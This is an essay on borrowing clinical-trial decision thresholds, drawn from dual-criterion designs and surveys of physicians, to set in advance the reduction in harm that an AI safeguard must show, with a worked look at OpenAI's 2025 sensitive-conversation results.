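# Setting the reduction in harm that an AI safety claim must exceed: what can be learned from how clinicians set decision thresholds

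## What a decision value is and what it decides

AI developers test a safeguard by counting how often a model gives harmful answers with and without it, then reporting the difference as a percentage. Suppose a developer reports that a new filter cut harmful answers by 30%. Even if the count is accurate, readers cannot tell whether the filter justifies releasing the model, because nobody said before the test how large a reduction would be enough. If the developer decides this after seeing the result, it has an interest in concluding that 30% is enough.

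Before a trial starts, some drug researchers agree with physicians on the smallest measured benefit that will count as success, which they call the decision value. For AI, it would be the smallest measured reduction in harm that would support deployment. No AI developer appears to have gone through the whole procedure, from asking people for the figure to requiring a release to meet it, so its use for AI is a proposal based on experience in medicine.

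### Two conditions for success

*Beyond p-values* (Roychoudhury, Scheuer and Neuenschwander, 2019) describes a trial design built around a decision value. It is called a dual-criterion design because a drug has to meet two criteria before development goes ahead. The three statisticians, one at Pfizer and two at Novartis, had used the design in many phase II trials, the middle stage of drug testing, which tests whether a drug works well enough to justify a large final trial.

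One criterion is statistical significance. In any trial, the patients who get the new drug may happen to do better for reasons unrelated to it. Statisticians therefore calculate how often chance alone would produce a result at least as good as the one observed if the drug's true effect were the null value, which means no improvement. That frequency is the p-value. The result is statistically significant if the p-value is below a limit that the researchers fixed beforehand, commonly 2.5% in final trials and 5% or 10% in early ones. A significant result is good evidence that the drug has some effect, but the effect may be very small.

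The other criterion is that the effect researchers estimate from the data must be large enough to pass the decision value, which Roychoudhury and colleagues call a "clinically motivated threshold". The estimate depends partly on chance, and nobody observes the drug's true effect directly, so an estimate that reaches the decision value does not prove that the true effect is that large.

Planners also consider statistical power, the probability that a trial will succeed if the drug truly has an effect of a stated size. They usually aim for 80% or 90%.

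The paper uses a cancer trial to show how these pieces fit together. Half the patients get the new drug and half get the comparison treatment, and researchers record how long each patient lives without the cancer getting worse. They compare the groups by the hazard ratio, which is the rate of death or worsening cancer in the new-drug group divided by the rate in the comparison group. A ratio of 1 means no difference, so 1 is the null value. A ratio of 0.80 means the rate is 20% lower with the new drug.

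In standard trial planning, the statistician picks a true effect that the trial should detect, here a 25% reduction, and sets the power at 90% and the limit on false alarms at 2.5%. The trial must then run until it has recorded 508 events (deaths or worsenings). With that many events, any estimated reduction of 16% or more is significant. Nobody chose the 16% directly; it follows from the other settings, and a physician might well think it too small.

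Suppose the physicians want to see an estimated reduction of at least 20%. In the dual-criterion design, that figure is set at the start, and the trial must have at least 309 events, the number at which an estimate of exactly 20% is just significant. The stricter requirement allows a smaller trial because fewer events make the estimate noisier, and a noisier estimate must be larger before researchers can rule out chance. By the paper's approximation, though, a drug that truly cuts the rate by 25% would pass the standard trial nine times in ten but the 309-event trial only about seven times in ten. Researchers can plan for more events than the minimum to give good drugs a better chance, but the 20% rule still applies. In a 508-event trial under that rule, an estimate of 17% would be significant but too small for a go decision.

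### The four outcomes

A result can meet or miss each criterion separately, so there are four possible outcomes. The table shows them for a decision value of 20% and a 2.5% limit on false alarms, using trials of different sizes.

| Events in the trial | Smallest significant reduction | Estimated reduction | Significant? | Reaches 20%? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 508 | 16% | 25% | Yes | Yes | Go |
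| 508 | 16% | 10% | No | No | No-go |
| 1,000 | 12% | 15% | Yes | No | Inconclusive |
| 100 | 32% | 25% | No | Yes | Inconclusive |

The two inconclusive results call for different responses. In the 1,000-event trial, the researchers know fairly well what the drug does, and its effect is smaller than the physicians asked for. In the 100-event trial, the drug looks good enough, but the evidence is weak, and more data could show whether it is. A trial planned to meet the 309-event minimum should produce this second kind of result only if it stops early. Roychoudhury and colleagues advise decision-makers in either situation to look at other information, such as safety, secondary outcomes and subgroups of patients.

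They also report a real lung-cancer trial of this kind, with a decision value of 0.70, a looser 10% limit on false alarms and 70 planned events. An estimated hazard ratio of 0.70 or lower meant go, anything above about 0.74 meant no-go, and anything in between was inconclusive. In their table, a useless drug has a 7% chance of a go, and a drug that halves the event rate has a 92% chance.

*Beyond the P Value* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) sorted cancer trials after they had finished. It classed IPSOS, a lung-cancer trial, as "positive but irrelevant" because the drug cut the death rate by a statistically significant 22% but raised median survival by only 1.1 months. The drug would have passed if the decision value had been a 20% cut in the death rate (a hazard ratio of 0.80). If nobody fixes the decision value before a trial, people can decide whether the drug passes by choosing, after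 seeing the data, whether to set the requirement as a percentage cut in the death rate or as months of survival.

By contrast, LEAP-002, a liver-cancer trial, narrowly missed statistical significance. It showed a 16% lower death rate, with a p-value of 0.023 against a limit of 0.019. Li and colleagues class it as a false negative, meaning that it missed a real benefit. The result would be inconclusive under a decision value of 15% and a no-go under one of 20%.

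For AI the large-sample case probably matters most, because a developer can test a model on far more prompts than a hospital can recruit patients. Take a filter that lowers the rate of harmful answers from 2.0% to 1.9%, a reduction of one-twentieth. If the developer tests a million independent prompts with the filter and a million without, that difference is about five times its standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation), so it is overwhelmingly significant. Hait (2026), in *When Is a Relevance Threshold Statistically Resolvable?*, makes the general point that more data make ever smaller effects detectable, so whether an effect differs from zero becomes visibly separate from whether it exceeds a boundary that matters. Hait also proves that if the boundary is very small compared with the noise in the data, no statistical procedure can reliably sort effects that matter from effects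 that do not. A developer who asks for a very small absolute fall in a rare harm may run into this problem.

A drug at 19% is hardly worse than one at 20%, and a similar objection applies to any fixed line. In *Delta Force*, the medical statistician Stephen Senn (2025) calls cutting results in two a bad habit and writes that "relevance is a matter of degree not kind." The dual-criterion design partly answers this objection, because a significant result just below the line leads to further discussion rather than automatic rejection. The line still matters because it determines who has to justify their position.

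### Figures that resemble the decision value

In medicine, the minimal clinically important difference is the smallest change in an outcome that patients or clinicians regard as worthwhile. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) gives the example of a trial of deaths from heart disease, where a 5% relative reduction would generally not change practice and a 20% reduction would. A team often should not adopt such a figure as its decision value, because a minimal clinically important difference and a decision value can leave out different considerations.

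The original definition of the minimal important difference covered side effects and cost. Wang and colleagues, quoted in the terminology review *Defining score interpretation thresholds for clinical outcome assessments*, found that 65 of 95 articles with a definition used a version that omitted these. The omission can change the threshold. *The smallest worthwhile effect on pain and function for rotator cuff repair* reports a study in which 56 people weighed the benefits of shoulder surgery against its harms. They wanted an improvement of 28 points on a 100-point scale over what they would get without the repair. That is the top of the range of published estimates of the minimal clinically important difference on that scale, which run from 13.5 to 28. An AI filter also has burdens, chiefly wrongful refusals, in which it blocks legitimate requests. A reduction in harm that users would otherwise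 welcome may not be worth those refusals.

A decision value is also specific to one decision. In the lung-cancer trial, patients on existing treatment went about five months before their disease worsened, and the experts wanted an estimated gain of at least two months, which corresponds to the hazard ratio of roughly 0.70. The team considered competing drugs and consulted marketing experts and health authorities as well as clinicians, so the value reflects commercial prospects as well as benefit to patients. That is defensible when a company is deciding where to spend its development money, but it would be harder to defend in a figure that an AI developer presents to the public as a safety requirement.

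A trial's target difference is not a decision value, though it is even easier to mistake for one. It is the true effect that a trial is made large enough to detect, such as the 25% reduction in the 508-event example. Cook, Julious and colleagues (2018) say in *DELTA2 guidance on choosing the target difference* that it should matter to at least one group with a stake in the result, such as patients, health professionals or regulators, but need not be the smallest difference that matters. They add that in many trial reports it seems to have been chosen for convenience or to fit the research budget. A target difference chosen that way is a poor guide to what patients need. Budgets influence the choice because halving the target difference quadruples the number of patients required in a typical trial.

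Roychoudhury and colleagues give another reason not to use the target difference as the decision value. Suppose a standard trial has 80% power to detect a hazard ratio of 0.667, a reduction of one-third. Its result is statistically significant if the estimated hazard ratio is 0.754 or lower, a reduction of about a quarter or more. If the estimate must instead reach 0.667, a drug that truly cuts the rate by one-third will pass only half the time, because the estimate is as likely to fall short of the true effect as to exceed it. The trial's power therefore drops from 80% to 50%, and nobody has asked a physician whether a reduction of one-third is necessary.

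Senn reaches the same 50% by a different argument. He defines the target difference as the effect "you would not like to miss", which is larger than the effect you would be happy to find. In his asthma example, the target is an extra 200 millilitres of air breathed out in one second. With the 80 patients per group that the trial needs, a measured gain of about 140 millilitres is already statistically significant. Insisting on a measured gain of 200 confuses the effect you would not like to miss with the effect you would be happy to find.

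*Relevant significance?* (Senn, 2025) proposes setting the bar for relevance at about 0.7 of the target, which restores the 80% power. But in a trial that goes to plan, every significant result then clears the bar, so the relevance criterion excludes nothing further. Roychoudhury and colleagues get the figure from physicians first, then adjust the size of the trial to fit it. That order seems right for a safety claim. The harm should determine the requirement, which should then determine how much testing the developer has to do.

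### A forecast and a requirement

These confusions arise because "How large will the effect be?" sounds like "How large must it be?" The answer to the first question is a forecast, while the answer to the second is a requirement.

Suppose a safety engineer predicts that a filter will cut harmful answers by 40%, and a test shows a cut of 22%. The prediction was wrong. Now suppose a patients' representative says that a medical chatbot must make 40% fewer dangerous errors before a hospital adopts it, and a test shows 22% fewer. The chatbot has failed the requirement, but no test result could prove the requirement wrong, because it expresses a value judgment about how much harm is worth accepting for a useful tool.

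The requirement is still open to criticism. The representative may believe that the errors injure fifty patients a year when they injure five, or may not know that a stricter chatbot would turn away people with urgent questions. Experts can supply such facts, which bear on the requirement. Once everyone agrees on the facts, someone must still decide how much weight to give the people on each side, and skill in predicting test results does not qualify a person to decide that.

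Trial planners have a similar dispute. The statistician Wong argued in 2023 that the size of a trial should depend only on a realistic estimate of the benefit, not on the minimum important difference. Parker and Cook (2023), in *The importance of clinical importance when determining the target difference*, replied that researchers often cannot tell what is realistic, which is why they run the trial, and that it is hard to justify putting patients through a study designed to find an effect too small to matter to them. They want a target difference to be both realistic and important. These two properties still need separate support, because evidence that a drug will probably achieve some effect does not show that the effect is worth having.

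Most formal methods for questioning experts deal with forecasts. Morgan's *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* defines the practice as seeking carefully reasoned judgments "about an uncertain quantity or process". A decision value is not an uncertain quantity in that sense, because there is no true figure for experts to estimate. In the University of Cambridge's *Experts Only*, the risk analyst Mark Burgman makes a similar distinction between estimates and predictions, which experts can help with, and advice on what to do, which "assumes the expert shares the same values and objectives as the decision makers". Physicians can perhaps assume this with some confidence about the patients they treat, but an AI developer's staff have less reason to assume it about the people a model might harm.

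In practice, a company risks using its forecast as the requirement. If the engineers expect a 30% reduction and the company adopts 30% as its decision value, the requirement depends on how well the product is expected to perform, so a weaker filter faces a lower requirement. Senn objects to a similar practice in trial planning, where some people set the target difference to the effect they believe a drug has. Detecting a smaller effect takes a larger trial, so a company that did this would spend the most money on its least promising drugs.

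The mistake is easy to make because the same people often answer both questions. Cook and colleagues list seeking opinions, through expert panels, surveys or interviews, as a way to learn both what difference is important and what difference is realistic. If someone asks a physician or a safety engineer only "What reduction would you look for?", the answer may be a forecast or a requirement, and nobody can tell which from the number alone.

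## How physicians have been asked, and what they answered

Researchers can get a figure for how much benefit is enough in several ways, some of which don't involve asking anyone. In the DELTA2 guidance, Cook and colleagues list seven methods for choosing a target difference. These methods can also support a decision value, but only if they establish which differences are important. A method that establishes only which differences are realistic produces a forecast.

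### Seven ways to justify a figure

| Method | What researchers do | What the figure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor | Link scores on a scale to a patient's or clinician's judgment that the patient has improved | Importance |
| Opinion-seeking | Ask clinicians, patients or others, through a panel, survey or interviews | Importance, realism or both |
| Health economic | Work out how much benefit would justify the extra cost | Importance |
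| Standardised effect size | Divide the difference by the spread of patients' scores and compare the result with conventional sizes (0.2 small, 0.5 medium, 0.8 large) | Importance |
| Distribution | Take a value larger than the measurement error of the scale | Importance |
| Review of the evidence | Take a value from earlier studies | Importance, realism or both |
| Pilot study | Run a small preliminary trial | Realism |

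Cook and colleagues recommend the anchor and opinion-seeking methods for finding out what is important. They advise against the distribution method and call the standardised effect size a last resort. To find out what is realistic, they recommend opinion-seeking and reviews of the evidence, because pilot trials are usually too small to help.

Liu, Ivenso and colleagues (2025) show how the anchor and distribution methods differ in a dementia study, *Three approaches to determining clinically meaningful benefit on the Cohen‐Mansfield Agitation Inventory*. The inventory records how often a patient shows each of 29 agitated behaviours. A fall in the score means little by itself, so the researchers looked at patients whom clinicians or carers had rated as minimally improved after one to three months. Their scores had fallen by about 11 points on average. The rating "minimally improved" is the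 anchor that gives the 11 points a meaning.

The distribution method involves no such judgment. In one common version, researchers take half the standard deviation of patients' scores (the standard deviation measures how widely the scores spread). Liu and colleagues tried this with patients' starting scores in two trials and got about 11 points in one and about 8 in the other, on the same scale. The second figure is smaller only because patients in that trial had more similar scores, not because anyone in it had said that a smaller improvement would be enough.

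Hislop, Adewuyi and colleagues (2014), in *Methods for Specifying the Target Difference in a Randomised Controlled Trial*, reviewed 777 studies and explained what is wrong with the other versions. One version relies on measurement error, but a change large enough to notice may not be worth having. Another takes the smallest difference that a study of a given size could detect, which is circular because a larger study would make a smaller difference "important". An AI developer would make the same mistake if it set its requirement at the smallest fall in harmful answers that its test could detect, because it could then lower the requirement by running more prompts.

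The health economic method does involve a judgment about what a benefit is worth in money. Hislop and colleagues give an example from infertility treatment, where surgery succeeds in 12% of cases. In vitro fertilisation is more expensive and would have to succeed in 27% to justify the extra cost, so the important difference is 15 percentage points. Few researchers use this method. It needs a lot of data, and Hislop and colleagues think patients and clinicians may resist building cost into the design of a trial.

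Opinion-seeking is the more useful of the two recommended methods for AI. Hislop and colleagues list the anchor method as suitable only for outcomes measured on a scale, and a harmful answer either occurs or does not. The anchor method is also usually applied to change within one patient. Cook, Hislop and colleagues (2015) point out in *Specifying the target difference in the primary outcome* that nearly all the literature on important differences concerns such change, whereas a trial compares two groups. A safeguard test likewise compares two sets of answers.

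Researchers have much less experience with opinion-seeking, however. Hislop and colleagues found 80 studies that used it, compared with 447 that used the anchor method. Trial planners have seldom used either. *A study of target effect sizes in randomised controlled trials* classified 107 trials in the journal *Health Technology Assessment*. The planners of 49 relied on a review of earlier evidence, those of 10 sought opinions, and none used an anchor. The reports of 21 trials mentioned no method.

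Without an agreed method, the figures vary widely. *What differences are detected by superiority trials* (Gayet-Ageron, Agoritsas and colleagues, 2010) excluded 135 of 334 otherwise eligible trial reports because the reports did not state the difference the trial was meant to detect or rule out. In the 200 trials analysed, the type of trial, the type of outcome and the field of medicine together explained less than a third of the variation in that difference. Some of the rest may reflect real differences between treatments, but the researchers also note that planners often start with a small difference and enlarge it until they can afford the trial.

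### What 544 obstetricians wanted

The fullest account of asking physicians is *Is it possible to estimate the minimal clinically important treatment effect* (Ross, Milne and colleagues, 2012). The researchers were planning a trial of progesterone, a hormone that might prevent premature birth. They expected that prolonging pregnancy by a day or two would not change anyone's practice, even if the effect was statistically significant, but they did not know how large a gain would. In 2006 they mailed a questionnaire to every obstetrician they could identify in Canada and received 544 completed replies, a response rate of about 42%.

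The questionnaire described three situations, each with a preventive treatment:

- a woman expecting twins or more, who would take progesterone daily through the vagina
- a woman with warning signs such as an earlier premature birth, who would have a weekly injection of progesterone
- a woman with a short cervix, who would have cerclage, an operation in which a surgeon stitches the cervix closed

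For each treatment, the obstetricians chose whether it would have to prolong pregnancy by at least one, two or three weeks before they would start using it in their practice.

Their answers yield an acceptance curve, which shows the share of respondents who would accept each size of benefit as enough. Someone who asks for one week would also accept two, so the share at two weeks includes everyone who chose one week or two weeks.

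| Pregnancy lasts longer by | Vaginal progesterone (523 answers) | Injected progesterone (521 answers) | Cerclage (519 answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 31.5% | 26.5% | 11.9% |
| 2 weeks | 71.1% | 67.9% | 37.2% |
| 3 weeks | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The paper's abstract gives 77.1% for vaginal progesterone at two weeks, but its table shows 372 of 523, which is 71.1%. The bottom row is 100% because the questionnaire offered no option above three weeks. An obstetrician who wanted five weeks, or who would never perform cerclage for this purpose, could only tick three or leave the question blank. The true figure for cerclage at three weeks may therefore be well below 100%.

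A gain of two weeks would persuade most of these obstetricians to use progesterone, a hormone, but little more than a third to use cerclage, an operation to stitch the cervix. Ross and colleagues attribute the difference to the burden on the patient. The same respondents tended to require a larger gain from cerclage than from progesterone, so the difference does not come from different people answering each question. However, the three situations also involved different patients, and some obstetricians may have required more because of the patient's short cervix, not because of the operation. A survey that varied only the treatment would have shown which explanation was right.

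Respondents' answers also varied with their own practice. Among obstetricians who already performed cerclage, 42% would have accepted a gain of two weeks or less, compared with 29% of those who did not. Ross and colleagues found no such pattern for progesterone, but very few respondents were prescribing it. The survey cannot show whether using a treatment leads physicians to accept a smaller benefit, or whether physicians who accept a smaller benefit are more likely to start using it. Either way, a panel made up mostly of current users would give a lower figure. The same could happen if an AI developer surveyed only people who already use its product.

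When Ross and colleagues asked obstetricians which result would best justify a new treatment, 72% chose less illness in the baby and only 18% chose a longer pregnancy. Yet nearly all of them were willing to state the benefit they required in weeks of added pregnancy. They presumably estimated how much the extra weeks would improve the babies' health, so two obstetricians who cared equally about the babies could have given different answers because their estimates differed. Asking people to state a requirement as a percentage of harmful answers raises the same difficulty, since respondents have to guess how many of those answers lead to injuries.

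Ross and colleagues conclude that no single minimum effect would persuade all clinicians. Their curves show that to satisfy at least half the respondents, the decision value must be two weeks for either form of progesterone and three weeks for cerclage. To satisfy three-quarters, it must be three weeks for all three treatments. The survey data do not determine what share is enough, so a planner still has to decide that.

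### What surgeons wanted before a stomach-cancer trial

A British survey twenty years earlier had far fewer respondents but better questions. In 1986 the Medical Research Council was planning a trial of two operations for stomach cancer. Western surgeons usually performed a limited operation, D1. Japanese surgeons performed D2, which removes more of the surrounding lymph nodes, and reported much better survival. But D2 was riskier and took more resources.

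*Sample size calculation for clinical trials* (Fayers, Cuschieri and colleagues, 1999) describes how the planners questioned 26 surgeons, three of whom sat on the trial's steering committee. The planners asked each surgeon for a requirement, meaning the difference in five-year survival that would lead them to choose one operation or the other. Surgeons could answer with a range. Below it they would perform D1, above it they would perform D2, and within it they would have no strong preference. Fayers and colleagues call this range the "range of equivalence". The planners asked separately for a forecast, in which each surgeon said how likely they thought each possible result was.

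The surgeons' average range of equivalence was 4.6 to 10.8 percentage points, so D2 had to save roughly one more patient in nine before the average surgeon would clearly prefer it. On average, the surgeons expected a gain of 9.4 points, just short of that. The committee members were more favourable to D2, with a range of 2 to 7 points and an expected gain of 13.1 points.

The planners followed the committee's forecast and assumed that D2 would raise five-year survival from 20% to about 33.5%, which called for 400 patients. The survey was an experiment and did not affect the design. If the planners had used the larger group's forecast of a 9.4-point gain, they would have needed nearly twice as many patients. By 1994 the committee expected a gain of 9.5 points and thought that 32% of D1 patients would survive five years. On those figures, the trial needed about 1,000 patients to reach the planned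 power of 90%, and with 400 its power was 54%.

The answers about requirements point to another problem, which more patients would not have solved. By the usual approximation, a 400-patient trial planned on these assumptions reaches statistical significance at a measured gain of about 8 points, where the average surgeon would still have been undecided. The trial could therefore have produced a significant result that left many surgeons operating as before. If the planners had set a decision value of about 11 points, the top of the average range, they would not have counted such a result as a success.

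The trial found no significant survival benefit from D2, and 13% of D2 patients died soon after surgery, compared with 6.5% of D1 patients. The forecasts were wrong, but that gave surgeons no reason to lower their requirement of an extra 11 points in return for a riskier operation.

Fayers and colleagues suggest that planners survey a wider group of specialists and perhaps leave out the design committee's views. Enthusiasts are the most likely to run a trial, and the engineers who build a safeguard are probably enthusiasts too. The surgeons' answers suggest that such people may overestimate what their project will achieve and also require too little of it.

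### How two months became a hazard ratio of 0.70

In the lung-cancer trial that Roychoudhury and colleagues describe, the team obtained a single agreed figure rather than a range of answers. They took the baseline, a median of about five months before the cancer got worse, from a literature review, and the required gain of two months from discussions with experts. The paper does not list patients among those consulted. It also doesn't report how many experts took part or how much they disagreed, so nobody can draw an acceptance curve from it.

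The team then converted months into a hazard ratio, the measure it would use to judge the trial. If the rate at which patients get worse stays constant over time, halving the rate doubles the median time. Raising the median from five months to seven therefore means cutting the rate to five-sevenths of what it was, a hazard ratio of 0.71, which the team rounded to 0.70. A ratio of 0.70 corresponds to a median of 7.1 months, so the rounding made the requirement slightly stricter.

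The conversion holds only for a baseline of five months. If patients in the comparison group had gone eight months before getting worse, a hazard ratio of 0.70 would mean a gain of 3.4 months, and a gain of two months would need a ratio of only 0.80. The team would then have had to know whether the experts cared about the two months or the proportion. An AI developer would face the same question if harmful answers turned out to be rarer than expected, because a 30% reduction would then prevent fewer of them.

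Roychoudhury and colleagues also describe a trial with no comparison group, where the requirement was in percentage points. From the literature and discussions with clinicians, the team took 7.5% as the share of patients whose tumours would shrink without any real benefit from the new drug, and it required an improvement of 10 points, to 17.5%. In a trial of 25 patients, that meant tumours had to shrink in at least five. The required rate was more than double the baseline, but it can't be ranked against a 30% reduction because the two figures measure different things.

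The two teams of statisticians formed different impressions of what physicians find easy. In the experience of Roychoudhury and colleagues, clinicians often find it easier to give a decision value than to choose a target effect and a level of power. Fayers and colleagues thought that many clinicians would find a single cut-off harder to give than a range. Neither team tested its impression. A range has the advantage of recording how unsure each person is, and a planner can still use its upper end as that person's requirement.

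### How the question changes the answer

Even when the treatment and the respondents stay the same, changing the outcome can change which group wants a larger benefit. In *Ursodeoxycholic acid in intrahepatic cholestasis of pregnancy*, Fleminger, Seed and colleagues (2020) surveyed 116 clinicians and 450 women who had had a liver condition that causes severe itching in pregnancy. They told both groups that patients typically rated their itch at 60 on a scale from 0 to 100, and asked how large a fall would be meaningful. The median answer was 30 points in both groups.

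Some women with the condition itch too badly to sleep through the night. They then asked what share of these women would have to start sleeping through before a clinician would prescribe a drug, or a woman would take it. The clinicians' median answer was 35% and the women's was 50%, so the women wanted considerably more from the drug. A planner who had seen only the answers about itch could have concluded that clinicians' answers were a good substitute for patients'.

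Answers also varied widely within each group. The middle half of the women's answers about sleep ran from 20% to 70%. About one in ten of the women (43 of 450) said they would consider taking a drug every day to lower their itch score by only 5 points. The drug's trial found a statistically significant reduction of about that size.

The number of points may matter less than what the points stand for. As well as using anchors, Liu and colleagues described patients with dementia to specialists and asked whether particular improvements would be noticeable. Agreement was 67% for improvements of 2 points, 83% for 4 points and 62% for 6 points, whereas it should have risen steadily if the specialists had responded only to the size of the change. Only 51% thought a 6-point fall in verbal aggression would be noticeable in a patient who was sexually disinhibited, while 96% thought a 4-point fall would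 be noticeable in a patient who paced restlessly. The 6-point changes all concerned the disinhibited patient, so the survey cannot fully separate the effect of a change's size from that of its setting, but it does show that specialists can value improvements with equal scores very differently.

The specialists also distinguished between a noticeable improvement and a worthwhile one. They largely agreed that an improvement was not worthwhile if it took 12 weeks to appear or did nothing to relieve carers. When Liu and colleagues added that the patient would have to take risperidone, an antipsychotic drug, only half thought a 2-point improvement was worthwhile. A single total for harmful answers could mislead in the same way, because a filter that removes a hundred rude replies would get the same score as one that removes a hundred wrong drug doses.

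People also differ over what "clinically relevant" means. Rathgeber, Krepper and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling assumptions about clinical relevance in patient-reported outcome data*, asked 92 clinicians, researchers and patients to explain the term in their own words. About half described something that matters to the patient. About a third described something that would change what a clinician does, such as a switch of treatment. Others mentioned a link to an objective measure, a statistical rule such as a 10% change, or what a doctor or relative would notice. Academic researchers mentioned consequences for practice more often than practitioners did (44% against 29%), and none of the five patients or patient representatives mentioned them. If a survey asks only for a "relevant" reduction, respondents may be answering different questions. Ross and colleagues mostly avoided this problem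 by naming a specific action, introducing the treatment into one's own practice.

How trial planners use the answers can matter as much as how they word the question. *A multi-centre randomized controlled trial comparing electrothermal arthroscopic capsulorrhaphy* concerns two operations for unstable shoulders. The investigators asked 15 patients for the smallest gain on a 100-point scale that they would call a significant improvement. The answers ran from 20 to 50, with a median of 30. The trial used the lowest answer, 20. The investigators had also agreed on that figure among themselves before seeing the patients' answers.

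A target difference of 20 points was a cautious choice, because a trial large enough to detect a gain of 20 points can also detect a gain of 30. But 20 would have been a lax decision value. It was the lowest figure any of the 15 patients gave, so a result of exactly 20 would have satisfied only the least demanding of them.

### Whether the answers last, and whether physicians act on them

Hislop and colleagues assessed the seven methods using literature up to January 2011. They found that nobody had tested whether opinion-seeking gives the same answer when repeated, checked its results against an independent standard, or shown that people ask for a larger benefit when a treatment carries more risk. The Canadian survey, published later, provides some evidence on the last point, but there is still little evidence on the other two.

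The stomach-cancer survey is the best test of whether physicians' answers stay the same over time. In 1994, before anyone outside the trial office had seen the results, the researchers put the same questions to 21 of the original 26 surgeons. The average range of equivalence had changed little over eight years, from 4.6–10.8 points to 5.4–10.6. This is encouraging, but individual surgeons' answers could have shifted in opposite directions without changing the average, and some of the surgeons had retired or left the field.

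The three committee members did change their minds. Their range rose from 2–7 points to 6.0–10.7, close to everyone else's, while their forecast fell from 13.1 points to 9.5. Three people are too few to support a general rule, but they required less improvement when they were more optimistic, which is a reason not to take a threshold from a product's supporters at the start of a project.

It is harder to establish whether physicians act on their stated requirements. Ross and colleagues say they do not know whether the answers reflect actual practice. Later trials found that progesterone did not prevent premature birth in multiple pregnancies, so an obstetrician who had asked for a two-week gain there had no such result to act on. For women at high risk who were expecting one baby, however, later studies found that both progesterone and cerclage can reduce premature birth, and that cerclage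 can also improve the baby's health. After those findings, researchers could compare what obstetricians had asked for with what they then did, but Ross and colleagues report no such comparison.

The itching study gives some reason to doubt clinicians' answers. According to surveys that Fleminger and colleagues cite, 97% of British obstetricians had used the drug for this condition, although a 2013 review of earlier trials had found that it relieved itching only slightly. Clinicians said they wanted a fall of 30 points, but their profession routinely prescribed a drug with a far smaller effect. Many may have prescribed it hoping to protect the baby, or because they had nothing better to offer, so the comparison does not prove that their answers were insincere.

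How much this matters depends on what the figure is for. A drug company wants to know what result will persuade physicians to prescribe, so an answer that does not predict behaviour is a bad one for its purpose. A safety requirement is meant to set a standard. Suppose hospital staff say that a chatbot must make 40% fewer dangerous errors, and the hospital later buys one that makes 10% fewer, perhaps because it is cheap. The staff's answer did not predict the purchase, but it may still have been a sound judgment about how safe the chatbot ought to be.

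## State the safety claim before asking anyone for a number

Two nurses may both ask for 40% fewer dangerous errors from a hospital chatbot, one thinking of wrong drug doses and the other of any misleading answer. They may not know how often the present chatbot makes either mistake. An average of their answers would have no clear meaning. Before asking anyone for a number, a developer has to decide which harm to count and in what unit, what to compare the new system with, and whether the reduction is relative or absolute. It also has to state how much weight severe cases get and how many legitimate requests the safeguard will block.

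### One update, three sets of results

In October 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) covers conversations about psychosis and mania, self-harm and suicide, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. More than 170 clinicians helped, for instance by writing ideal answers and rating the model's. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad answers, and it treats any answer that does not fully comply with them as falling short.

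The company estimated how often answers in live traffic fell short, asked clinicians to compare the new model's answers with an older model's, and ran automated tests on more than 1,000 difficult conversations for each topic.

| Topic | Fall in live traffic | Fall according to clinicians | Compliance in automated test | Implied fall in non-compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 65% | 39% (677 answers) | 27% to 92% | 89% |
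| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% (630 answers) | 77% to 91% | 61% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 42% (507 answers) | 50% to 97% | 94% |

The last column is calculated from the compliance rates that OpenAI reported for its automated tests. In the test on psychosis and mania, non-compliant answers fell from 73 in 100 to 8 in 100, which is a fall of 65 percentage points, or a relative reduction of 89%. The 65% fall in live traffic is also a relative reduction, and it matches the 65 points only by coincidence.

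If the required reduction in bad answers about psychosis and mania had been 50%, the update would have passed on two measures and failed on the third. Among the topics, self-harm had the largest reduction in bad answers according to clinicians but the smallest on the automated test.

The results differ partly because their baselines differ. The live-traffic and automated results compare the new model with the August 2025 version of GPT-5, while the clinicians compared it with GPT-4o, an older model. The baseline alone probably does not explain why the clinicians found smaller reductions, because if GPT-4o was worse than GPT-5, comparing the new model with GPT-4o should have shown a larger improvement.

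The conversations also differ. OpenAI built its automated tests around cases its existing models handled badly, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), part of the company's published record of its safety tests. Choosing cases this way can exaggerate an improvement. Suppose two models each fail in 10% of conversations and their failures are unrelated. If a developer tests both only on conversations where the old model failed, the old model fails every time and the new one fails one time in ten. The test shows a 90% reduction although neither model is better. OpenAI's tests were less extreme, since the August model passed some cases on every topic. But a fair comparison needs conversations chosen without regard to how the old model did. The reduction also depends on which automated test is used. On two other self-harm tests in the addendum, one about intent and one about instructions,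 non-compliant answers fell by 47% and 44% rather than 61%.

Clinicians graded one set of answers, and AI models graded the automated tests. Clinicians agreed with each other about whether an answer was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. Some of this agreement could be due to chance, because if half the answers were undesirable, two clinicians who guessed at random would agree half the time.

Grading errors also tend to shrink the measured reduction. Suppose undesired answers truly fall from 40 in 100 to 10, a 75% reduction, but the grader misjudges one in ten undesired answers and one in ten acceptable ones. The measured number then falls from 42 to 18, a reduction of only 57%. A hospital that required a 60% reduction would reject the model because of the grader's mistakes.

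Automated graders can mark allowed responses as failures. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the new model scored 86.8% on a test of hateful content, against 94.3% for its predecessor. The company traced the low score to requests to translate offensive text, which its policies allow. A safety claim should name the grader, and the developer should measure the grader's error rate before anyone sets a requirement.

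### What to count, and in what unit

None of these figures is a count of people who came to harm. A non-compliant answer is a surrogate, something measured in place of the outcome people care about because it is easier to measure. The Canadian obstetricians also accepted a surrogate when they stated their requirements in weeks of pregnancy. Counting non-compliant answers is useful only if reducing them also reduces harm, and OpenAI's October figures contain no evidence that it does. An answer can be non-compliant because it omits a helpline number or because it affirms a delusion. Correcting a thousand omissions might prevent fewer injuries than correcting ten affirmed delusions.

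Developers can rarely count injuries directly, because they don't see what happens to users after conversations end. But they can tell respondents how many of every 1,000 non-compliant answers probably led to harm that a better answer would have prevented. If informed estimates run from 1 to 50, respondents should see that range instead of having to guess.

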